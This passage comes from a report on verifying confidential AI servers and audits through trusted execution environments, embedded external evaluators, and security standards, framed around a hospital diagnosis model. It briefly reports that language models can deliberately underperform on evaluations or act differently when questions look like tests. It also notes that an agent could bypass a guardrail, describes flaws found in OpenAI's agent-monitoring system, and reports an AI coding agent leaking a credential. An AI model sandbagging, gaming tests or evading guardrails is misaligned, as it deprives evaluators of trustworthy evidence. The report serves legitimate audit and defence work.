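A start-up script like that should change the measurement, and the key service should then withhold its keys. In 2025 zkSecurity found that the measurement in dstack's default test setup covered the script, but the key service gave out the original keys whatever the measurement was. The certifier can test for this by adding a harmless line to the hospital server's start-up script and requesting the key to the weights.

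The key service itself needs a record of changes. According to the registry, Phala's key service had no log of upgrades and no outside review, and it identified its software by labels that could later point to different code. An examiner who approved such a service couldn't be sure that it was still running the same code a month later.

For each update to the hospital's server, the certifier should be able to find the source code, the reproducible build, the transparency log entry and the reviewer's name. It should also check that the developer assigns each finding to someone, with a deadline for fixing it or explaining why they won't.

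Ordinary operating logs can leak the data that the TEE protects. The certifier could send records containing unusual phrases, deliberately cause some errors, and then search all the logs, crash reports and performance data for those phrases. It should also ask how long the developer keeps any samples of prompts. Together AI, another provider, said that an AI coding agent had exposed a login credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July.

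### Clients that refuse to connect

These checks protect the hospital only if its computer acts on the results. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only records attestations where nobody looks. Phala's *Private Inference* leaves the decision to trust a server to the customer's program, which can keep its own list of approved measurements. A program without such a list could accept a genuine TEE running the wrong software.

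Strict clients can catch real problems. In May, one called hermes-agent detected that a NEAR AI service was answering a request for a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model. Venice, by contrast, published instructions for AI agents that included none of the standard verification steps, so an agent that followed them would trust the first key it received.

To test the hospital's computer, the certifier could set up a fake server and present each of these faults:

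| What the fake server presents | What could go wrong if the computer accepts it |
|---|---|
| A valid attestation recorded the day before | An attacker who broke into a TEE once could reuse its attestation and keys indefinitely |
| A genuine TEE running a development image | The operator could log in and read records |
| Firmware that claims newer patches than its certificate shows | An attacker could exploit a known flaw |
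| An attestation for a different model | The hospital could receive diagnoses from a model it hadn't approved |
| No attestation, or no reply at all | An attacker could turn off the protection by blocking the check |

The computer should send no patient data in any of these cases. The last case will probably be the most common. In the registry's May snapshot, two of Venice's four models didn't answer within 60 seconds and a third had no attestation available. Staff waiting for a diagnosis will be tempted to continue anyway, so the certifier should also look for any button or setting that lets them, since it would have much the same effect as the bypass mode on Phala's server.

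## Auditing models and training without exposing them

A server can pass all of these tests and still run a model that gives bad diagnoses. Suppose a medical institute has 2,000 patient cases with confirmed diagnoses and offers to test the model. The institute won't show the cases to the developer, because the developer could train the model on them and get a nearly perfect score, and the developer won't give the institute the weights. The hospital wants proof that the model the institute tested is the one answering its doctors.

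The developer has good reason to be careful about sharing a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

The institute could instead send its cases to the developer's ordinary service and score the answers. But the developer could then read the cases, or answer them with a better model than the one it sells.

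### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that both sides can check. In the hospital case, it would work like this:

1. The developer and the institute each check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The developer then encrypts the weights for it, and the institute encrypts its test program and cases.
2. The TEE decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops a malicious test program or model from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
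3. Only one overall result comes out. The hardware signs a statement linking it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the cases. The statement goes into a transparency log, and the TEE shuts down.
4. When the hospital's server starts, it fetches this statement from the log and hashes the weights the developer has loaded. If the hashes don't match, the server stops.
5. With each diagnosis, the hospital receives a signed statement linking the model, the record, the answer and the test result. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the hospital can show a regulator which model produced it.

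The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. The model was a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarizing documents) and ToxicChat (user messages, some meant to provoke toxic answers). They repeated the tests without a TEE, and again with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

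| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for a processor that isn't running a TEE. At the prices in the table, the TEE version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

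That may still be acceptable for a test that the institute runs once per release. At the prototype's speed, 500 answers of 256 tokens each would take about 19 hours and cost about $7. But that speed is too slow for steps 4 and 5, because a doctor would have to wait more than two minutes for a 256-token diagnosis. The paper expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that they couldn't yet work in groups. Newer protected GPUs can work in groups at close to normal speed with adapted software, so the hospital's own server could probably run both the test and the model.

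Running both there would also avoid a problem with models that are too big for the test machine. The developer can have a TEE compress such a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The institute then tests the small version, while the hospital uses the large one. The signature shows where the small model came from but not that the two behave alike, and in the prototype's tests the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU. The GPU tests also differed in how much text the model could process at once. A certifier should require tests of the exact file the hospital will use.

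Chance affects the result too. In another run without a TEE, on a machine with more processor cores, the compressed model scored 48.6% on MMLU, four points below the run in the table. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. With a pass mark of 50%, the same model would have passed one test and failed the other, and a TEE would have signed either result. The institute should fix the number of runs in advance so that the developer can't repeat the test until the model passes and publish only that result.

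Someone also has to read the test program, because it could be written to report a pass whatever the model did, or to hide a few secrets about the weights in the result. In this design, the auditor shows its program and data to a regulator but not to the developer, so the developer and the hospital both depend on the regulator's review.

### The pilot with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

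OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a different arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say it was the first practical test that they knew of using the NVIDIA H100's protected mode for an AI evaluation between two organizations.

Neither Anthropic nor the Institute supplied anything secret. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the Institute provided five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. OpenMined provided the software and set up a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and one H100 GPU.

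Each organization also made a fake version of its asset in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the fakes, and both organizations then reviewed the code and the rules for using the real assets. After both signed, the model and data went to the protected machine over encrypted connections. The machine ran the model on the five rows, sent the results only to the researcher, and shut down.

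The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, which would take much longer for a real evaluation with thousands of lines of code. Some participants wanted a simple sign that the result was sound, like the lock icon in a web browser.

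In the pilot, two organizations agreed on a computation and ran it without exchanging their files, but this didn't show that they would trust the arrangement with a valuable model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide, and OpenMined was still working on a way to conceal it. Trask and colleagues also warn that in a large cluster of protected GPUs, the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak secrets about the model.

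Both sides read the evaluation code, so the developer didn't have to trust a regulator, whereas it would have to under Schnabl and colleagues' design. But the developer may learn from the code what the auditor is looking for. This hardly matters for the hospital's model, since the program only compares diagnoses and the cases can stay secret. It would matter more for a test of whether a model deceives its users.

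### Certificates for datasets, models and software

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a more general Nokia Bell Labs tool that anyone can download. The owner of a confidential file uploads it to a TEE along with a public program that measures some property of the file. The program runs without network access. A controller in a second TEE then signs a certificate containing hashes of the file, the program and the output. Anyone can check the certificate later, even after both TEEs have shut down.

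CACTEE ran 12 examples on a server with an H100 GPU. For instance, it extracted the properties of images in a standard test set in eight and a half minutes, ran a science benchmark on a 135-million-parameter language model in 65 minutes, and built a Linux kernel from source in about an hour.

The last example suggests a way to check a company that keeps its source code secret, as Apple partly does. The company could build its software inside a TEE with a public build program, then publish the certificate alongside the reference value. Outsiders would know that this program had built the software from one fixed set of files, though they couldn't read the files.

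The certificate can also include estimates of where the computation took place and how much energy it used. CACTEE estimates the location partly by timing messages to machines in known places. This method may fail near a border, and a dishonest cloud company could distort the result by routing the traffic through another country.

Akkus and Rimac assume that nobody has broken the TEE, and leave physical attacks out of scope. The controller relies on Intel's SGX, so a developer with a stolen SGX key could forge a certificate with any score. A certificate may have to last for years, so even a key stolen later could be used to forge a backdated one. Recording each certificate in a transparency log on the day of the test would help, because a buyer could then reject any certificate that was first logged after the theft.

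### Claims about training

A developer might want to prove which data it used to train a model. In principle, the TEE could hash the starting weights, the training program and the data, run the training, hash the finished weights, and sign all four hashes. If the hospital's server later reported the same final hash, the hospital would know how the developer had made the model.

Auditing models and training without exposing them is still mostly a proposal. Akkus and Rimac name training as a use for CACTEE, and a model's certificate can include the certificates of its datasets, but none of their 12 examples trains a model. They mention Atlas, which uses TEEs to record training settings and operations but requires developers to disclose their code and data. Schnabl and colleagues give a procedure for compressing a model in a TEE and suggest extending it to fine-tuning, but they don't report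 how long compression takes.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since protected mode slowed training on eight GPUs only modestly, though large training runs use many more. The evidence may also be incomplete, because the hospital's developer probably started with another company's general-purpose model. Unless that company also trained inside a TEE, the signed record covers only the final stage of training.

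Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the developer trained on the institute's 2,000 cases. A program in a TEE could search the training data for them without showing the data to the institute or the cases to the developer. It would find exact copies but might miss reworded ones. It also couldn't search data the developer had withheld, so the result would mean little unless the TEE had also recorded the training itself. Even a complete record would only identify the files used. If a doctor had mislabeled a thousand scans, the record wouldn't reveal the errors.

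### Proof that a guardrail ran

Many developers use a guardrail, a program that blocks a model's dangerous or false answers, but a customer normally can't tell whether it is switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program inside a TEE. The developer's private AI agent loads afterward, and every request and answer has to go through the wrapper. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the wrapper and guardrail and includes a hash of the request and answer.

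The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEE. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times and the signed statement and the answer 100 times each. The customer's check detected every change. The TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The TEE machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine big enough to run the agent.

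The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. One used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. The other, a fact-checking program called Loki, missed 19% of the false answers. The customer would have received a valid proof with each of these mistakes.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test answers against it until some harmful ones get through. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

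The prototype also sent messages to Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter. The signature covered only the program that made the call, so customers had to trust the service to run the right model and return its real verdict. The hospital couldn't use this version because patient records would leave the TEE for checking. The developer would have to run the guard model on the protected server.

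### What has been built so far

| Claim | Status | Tried on | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model got this score | Working prototype | 8-billion-parameter model, compressed, no GPU | A test on a large model |
| Two organizations ran a test without sharing files | One pilot | GPT-2 and five rows of data | Real secrets, hidden architecture |
| This dataset, model or build has this property | Working open-source tool | Datasets, small models and software builds | Protection against stolen SGX keys |
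| This guardrail checked this answer | Working prototype | OpenClaw agent | A guard model inside the TEE |
| This small model came from this large one | Procedure published | No measurements reported | A working test |
| This model came from this training data | Mostly proposed | No CACTEE example | Evidence for the starting model |

### From a signed score to a safe model

Suppose everything works and the hospital receives a valid statement that its model correctly diagnosed 97% of the institute's 2,000 cases. This is good evidence about those cases, but how much it shows about the hospital's patients depends on things the hardware can't measure.

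A high test score can hide important failures. If 10 of the 2,000 cases involve a rare cancer, a model that misses all 10 can still score 99.5%. The institute may also have collected its cases at hospitals with better scanners or younger patients. Even if a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 500 representative cases, its true rate could be as high as about six per 1,000 patients, at the usual 95% confidence level. A certifier should therefore ask for separate scores for each important disease and group of patients. Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only one aggregated result, so the institute would have to change the design or run several tests.

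The model may also behave differently outside the test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately do badly on an evaluation. A model could also behave well because the questions look like a test. If the same server handles test requests and ordinary ones, encryption can keep the developer from telling them apart. But the model still reads each question, so the institute has to make its test cases look like ordinary records, with the usual abbreviations and missing values.

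Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which also includes things like the user interface, data sources and safety filters. The same weights can produce accurate diagnoses with one set of instructions and poor ones with another. If the signed statement covers only the weights, the developer could change the instructions after the test and keep the score. The statement should cover everything that affects the answer, and a change to any of it should require a new test.

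A poor test can do more harm when its result is signed, because a buyer may see that the cryptography is strong and assume the evidence is too. Along with the score, a certificate for the hospital's model should name the test, the number of cases and the kinds of patients they came from.

### Letting people in

The alternative is to give outside experts access to the model and the company. This is how most serious AI audits work today. Hurel and colleagues, at the British defense think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts and a series of workshops to map the security risks. They use three levels of access:

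- **AL1:** The evaluator can ask the model questions and read basic documentation.
- **AL2:** The evaluator also gets part of the internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each word, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **AL3:** The evaluator gets everything, including the weights, training data and design documents.

These levels describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the AAL grades, which describe how much confidence an audit gives.

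The framework rates risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks for each type of access. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous. Asking the model questions is one of the safest, but an evaluator could collect enough answers to train an imitation, and a TEE would not prevent that. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every other risk worse.

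The recommended controls include trusted execution environments (TEEs) for access to weights, machines that can't export files, session logs, and logins that expire automatically. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for this kind of access. A certifier could adopt many of the controls as they stand. The ratings are indicative, since they rest on expert judgment, published research and a small number of public incidents. Google supported the project.

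### The evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave offices and company computers to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues.

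METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR's arrangement as the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do limited reviews and need permission to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

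Anthropic generally withholds customer data, legal advice and details of its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six evaluators can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

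A trusted execution environment (TEE) could let METR check whether a model has a particular component without seeing the rest of its architecture. A program that both METR and the developer had read would examine the design inside the TEE and return only "yes" or "no".

### The evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. Goodfire studies what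 happens inside the models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a company can control an audit without blocking it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI provides a formal "attestation" (here a statement by the company, with no hardware involved). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

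In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't already approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what gets investigated.

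The critics are right that this falls short of the promise. The four assessments could still be useful for the narrow questions they cover, but as thezvi points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A certifier should therefore not treat them as an audit of the company.

Earlier reviews show that short visits can uncover flaws but limit how much evaluators can check themselves. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, and found several flaws in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. In a separate investigation of a security incident,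 three researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was worse than their own.

Evaluators can at least disclose what their reports leave out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

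### What each method can find

| Question | Signed technical evidence | People inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that took the test? | Yes, at every connection | Only while they are checking |
| Did anyone alter the score? | Shows a change after the test program ran | May notice, if they see the records |
| Does the test measure the right thing? | No | Yes, if they know the subject |
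| Did staff ignore a warning? | No | Yes, if they can talk freely and read messages |
| Has the company installed a promised fix? | Yes, if someone has examined the new version | Yes, if they return |
| Is there another, untested model in use? | Only on machines that send attestations | Possibly, with wide access |

A human evaluator can follow up on something unexpected, such as an engineer's complaint about strange results, while a test program runs only the tests someone wrote. But evaluators are not always present, depend on the company for access, and may come to like the people they are judging. A signed measurement avoids these problems and costs almost nothing to repeat.

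The two methods work best when the people decide what to measure. For the hospital's model, a certifier could spend several weeks with the developer, reading records of failed tests and complaints and interviewing staff without a manager present. The institute could then add test cases based on the certifier's findings and run the test on the hospital's server. The certifier would publish the hash of the complete system it had reviewed, and the hospital's computer would run only a system with that hash.

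The same approach would have helped after the review of OpenAI's monitoring system. If the corrected software had run in a TEE, METR and Redwood could have examined it once and then checked remotely that OpenAI was using it. They would still have needed someone inside OpenAI to find out whether any agents were running outside the monitored system.

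## What existing standards require and what a certification scheme would add

A certifier who had done all this work on the hospital's server would still need a published standard to judge the results against. No single standard covers the whole server, but several documents cover parts of it, and a seller can easily make one sound like another. A company that "follows NIST guidance" may only have copied an example from a draft, while a company with a FIPS 140-3 certificate has had one of its products tested by a laboratory.

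### Formats, guidance, requirements and certificates

A technical format specifies how a machine records evidence so that other companies' programs can read it. Guidance describes threats, good practice or a worked example, but sets no pass-or-fail requirements. A requirements standard lists what a product must do. A certification scheme adds approved laboratories, a body that issues certificates, and rules for withdrawing them.

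| Document | Kind | Subject | Who checks | Does it reach AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Format | A signed record of what an AI system ran | Whoever receives the record | NVIDIA's H100; a general GPU option is planned |
| NIST IR 8320E | Guidance (draft) | One example of releasing a key to a protected virtual machine | Nobody | No |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Guidance (draft) | Threats to the computers in an AI data center | Nobody | Yes, as a source of threats |
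| ETSI TS 104 033 | Requirements | Platforms that train or run AI models | Not specified | Yes |
| FIPS 140-3 | Scheme | Hardware and software that encrypts data and holds keys | Accredited laboratories, then two government agencies | Only a cryptographic part inside one |
| Common Criteria | Scheme | Whatever security functions the manufacturer lists | Licensed laboratories, then a certification body | It could |
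| ISO/IEC 4922 and 18033-6 | Technical specifications | Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption | Nobody | No |

Many data centers already have certificates or audit reports under general security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares these and several NIST frameworks with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It finds that many of their controls still apply but were not designed for AI training. For instance, security staff normally inspect traffic at chosen points in a network, but the links between accelerators have no such points. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that developers save during training in case of a crash.

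The paper covers only data centers with one owner and one tenant. The hospital's rented server adds a problem because its owner is among the parties the others don't trust.

### ETSI's requirements for AI platforms

The closest match for the server is TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, which the European standards body ETSI published in May 2026. In its press release, ETSI (2026) describes it as a systematic security baseline for the platforms that train and run AI models.

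ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A platform must use secure boot, disable external physical interfaces such as debugging ports after manufacture, and forbid remote logins with full administrator rights. It must also process models and data in isolated environments and isolate each customer's share of an accelerator from the others. A check against the rule on remote logins might have caught Phala's development images.

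But several protections the hospital needs are only recommendations. These include checking that nobody has altered the model before it runs, isolating accelerators with hardware instead of software, and protecting the connection between the processor and the accelerator. A platform could apparently meet every requirement and still send patient records to its GPUs unencrypted.

The main text mentions remote attestation only in an example of how to implement secure boot. An annex covers confidential computing in more detail. In the procedure it describes, an administrator requests a protected environment, and the TEE on the main processor measures its own side of that environment. The TEE then has the accelerator measure its side, checks the result and, if the policy requires it, agrees on an encryption key with the accelerator. It then notifies the platform's management software that the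 environment is ready. The hospital has no part in this procedure, so it would have to trust the administrator's statement that the environment is protected.

Another annex states that even the hypervisor's administrator can't get into the finished environment, which is nearly the claim the hospital wants. But both annexes are "informative", so nobody has to follow them. In March 2026 the committee also changed "shall" to "should" in its descriptions of the security components.

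ETSI also recommends a model bill of materials, a list of the data, earlier models and other components used to build a model. The developer supplies the information and the platform signs it. The signature would show that nobody had changed the list since it was signed, but the developer could still have left out a dataset. ETSI warns that a detailed list could help attackers, and suggests keeping some entries private.

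The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, calls the requirements "concrete and actionable" in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, and some of them are. For example, a tester can try to log in remotely as an administrator. But "secure and isolated environments" could mean isolation from other customers or from the cloud company's own staff, and a platform might provide only the first. ETSI gives no test procedures and names no certifier, so two honest examiners could reach different conclusions about the same server.

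### Two NIST drafts

In the NIST draft IR 8320E, Bartock and colleagues run an encrypted model on sample health data. Their example uses a small Microsoft cloud machine with an Intel processor and no GPU. The machine gets a signed token from Intel's online verifier and sends it to Intel's key broker, which compares it with a policy. The broker then requests the key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy. The draft's comment period closed on July 13, 2026, and no final version has appeared.

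The hospital's developer could usefully copy the two policies, because an insider who could edit only one of them might still be unable to release the key to the weights. But to keep the demonstration simple, it stores passwords in an unencrypted file and turns off a check on the key broker's digital certificate, and both shortcuts are unsafe to copy. Draft IR 8320E warns against storing passwords this way in a real system. NIST's notice about the draft calls it an example approach and a blueprint, so a company cannot truthfully say it "complies" with IR 8320E.

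The other draft, SP 800-239, is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Its comment period closed on September 25, but it has not been finalized. Guo and Tomlinson say that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data center security. They describe the same standoff as in the hospital case, a "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators. In one short passage, they recommend confidential computing as a way to keep data hidden from the operators.

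The draft adds two threats that a certifier of the hospital's server should consider. The first is the baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. It runs independently of the host's operating system and can install firmware or change how the server starts. A tester playing the dishonest administrator should therefore attack through this controller as well as through the host's software.

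The other is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. Attestation would not reveal such a fault, because the right program would be running on a genuine chip.

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computers. They leave buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a related project, although several of the hospital's hardest questions are about who can enter the server room. NIST intends to base security guidelines on their analysis, and these could be an overlay like the SL5 draft.

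### TRACE, a common record of what ran

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records about AI agents and other protected programs. It uses the Entity Attestation Token as an envelope and adds existing formats for software builds, identities and transparency logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* compares a TRACE record to a tamper-proof receipt. *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample for an agent that processes payments:

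| Field | Content of the sample | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | How the developer trained it, and how well it works |
| Runtime | AMD's SEV-SNP, with a measurement | Whether a GPU was involved and protected |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, with enforcement on | Whether the rules are any good |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whether someone labeled the data correctly |
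| Tool use | Three calls, with a hash of the transcript | What the agent did in those calls |
| Build | The build program and a grade for the build process | Whether anyone reviewed the code |
| Appraisal | The verifier's favorable verdict | Whether the verifier is honest and competent |

The hospital could keep such a record with each diagnosis, and a regulator could read records from different sellers with the same program, which would solve part of the problem of comparing their evidence. But the sample has only one runtime entry, while the hospital's server has a main processor and eight GPUs. A profile for AI servers would have to specify how to list all nine chips, so that a seller couldn't leave out one that failed.

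TRACE also has no pass mark. A record could accurately describe a badly protected server, just as a receipt can accurately list spoiled food.

The format is new and could still change. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 at a conference it created, and the current version is a developer preview. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators. OPAQUE (2026) says the Linux Foundation will govern TRACE and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, will host the technical work. It also reports 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated build systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the download count is weak evidence that anyone relies on the records.

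### FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria and ISO/IEC

FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria are different because a company can apply, fail and try again. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or programs that encrypt data and store keys. Accredited private laboratories test each module, then NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and issue the certificate.

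FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. At Level 2, a hardware module has to show visible signs if someone opens it. At Level 3, it has to erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it needs protection on every side and has to withstand or respond to extreme temperatures and voltages. A FIPS certificate would be good evidence for the security of the device that stores the developer's key. It wouldn't show that the loader protects patient records, because the loader is outside the module. Using an approved cipher also doesn't guarantee security. The TEE.fail attack worked on processors that encrypted their memory with AES, an approved cipher.

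Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, can cover almost any product. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and the threats they should counter. A licensed laboratory then tests those claims. The grades, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. A product with a high grade may therefore protect less than a lower-graded one whose target is broader. If GPU makers wrote their own targets, each could leave out physical attacks, as Intel and AMD already do in their threat models.

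Buyers can prevent this with a protection profile, a shared security target for one type of product. Common Criteria has profiles for products such as smart cards, but no widely used one for AI accelerators. Writing one would probably be the quickest way to bring GPUs into an existing scheme. The EU has run its own version of Common Criteria, called EUCC, since February 2025. EUCC certificates last up to five years, and the scheme has rules for handling new vulnerabilities and for suspending or withdrawing certificates.

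ISO/IEC's work on secure computation is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC 4922 defines multi-party computation and describes methods based on splitting secrets into shares. ISO/IEC 18033-6 covers two homomorphic encryption schemes. These schemes can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them together, so they couldn't run a language model on their own. Standards for fully homomorphic encryption are still in development. Neither published standard has its own certification scheme, so a seller can cite them but can't be certified under them.

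### Requirements compared

In this table, "required" and "advised" refer to the text of a standard. "Tested" means a laboratory checks the item, and "optional" means a laboratory checks it only if the security target includes it. The FIPS column applies only to the cryptographic module.

| Requirement | ETSI | NIST drafts | TRACE | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria | What none of them covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
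| Hardware isolation | Advised | Advised | Recorded | No | Optional | The processor and eight GPUs tested as one machine |
| Physical protection | Debugging ports only | No | No | Tested | Optional | A complete AI server that someone opens while it is running |
| Attestation | Example only | Example only | Recorded | No | Optional | Proof that the hospital's computer rejects bad results |
| Software review | No | Advised in general terms | Build recorded | Tested | Optional | Every program that can read a patient's record |
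| Key control | Advised | Example only | No | Tested | Optional | Everyone who can change the key-release policy |
| Model provenance | Advised | Advised | Weights hashed | No | No | Whether the stated training history is true |
| Updates | Required | Advised | Recorded | New review | New review | A review fast enough for frequent AI software releases |
| Revocation | No | Mentioned | No | Certificate | Certificate | Withholding the model's key when a certificate ends |

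ETSI takes its rules on updates from its standard for consumer smart devices. The SL5 draft and MITRE's framework would fill some of the gaps in the last column, but neither has a certification body. Passing the Weight Custody Manifest's public tests doesn't certify a real server either.

Specialists at a NIST workshop in January 2026 asked for much of what existing standards lack. According to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), their priorities included unified standards, several tiers of assurance, ways for different manufacturers' trust systems to work together, and guidance for AI hardware.

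### What a higher standard would add

A higher standard could start by specifying the evidence every company has to produce. For a server like the hospital's, the evidence would include attestations from all the chips, the approved measurements, the key-release policy, a map of every place someone could read a record, and the results of a common set of tests. TRACE could carry some of this evidence.

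Each certificate would also state which type of attacker it covers. A standard could define a few types, such as another customer, an administrator who controls the host, and someone who can open the server. Common Criteria laboratories already rate attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they need. By those criteria, TEE.fail is a fairly easy attack because it is quick and cheap. An attack also gets easier once researchers publish instructions, so a laboratory might have to lower a server's rating even though the server had not changed.

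Independent laboratories would run the tests. A public register should list failed and abandoned applications as well as successful ones, because buyers would learn little if a company could apply to several laboratories and publish only its best result.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI systems change constantly. If the certifier published a signed list of approved measurements for the hospital's computer to check, the list would need an expiration time. If each list lasted 24 hours, the hospital might keep trusting a server for up to a day after the certifier withdrew its approval. If each lasted an hour, an outage at the certifier that went on longer than that would stop every hospital from getting diagnoses. A list that lasts a day, plus an emergency notice that takes effect immediately, would be a reasonable compromise.

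Reviews would also have to be faster than those in existing schemes. Applicants for FIPS certificates have often waited more than a year, by which time a developer might have released dozens of versions of its loader. The scheme could review chips slowly and thoroughly, because they rarely change, and give each new version of the loader a short review of the changes.

Companies would have to disclose failures and respond to warnings like the one about NEAR AI's missing password. A standard could require a company to tell the certifier about a suspected breach within 72 hours and to answer every credible report of a flaw by a deadline. The certifier would publish the details once a fix was available, or earlier if attackers were already using the flaw.

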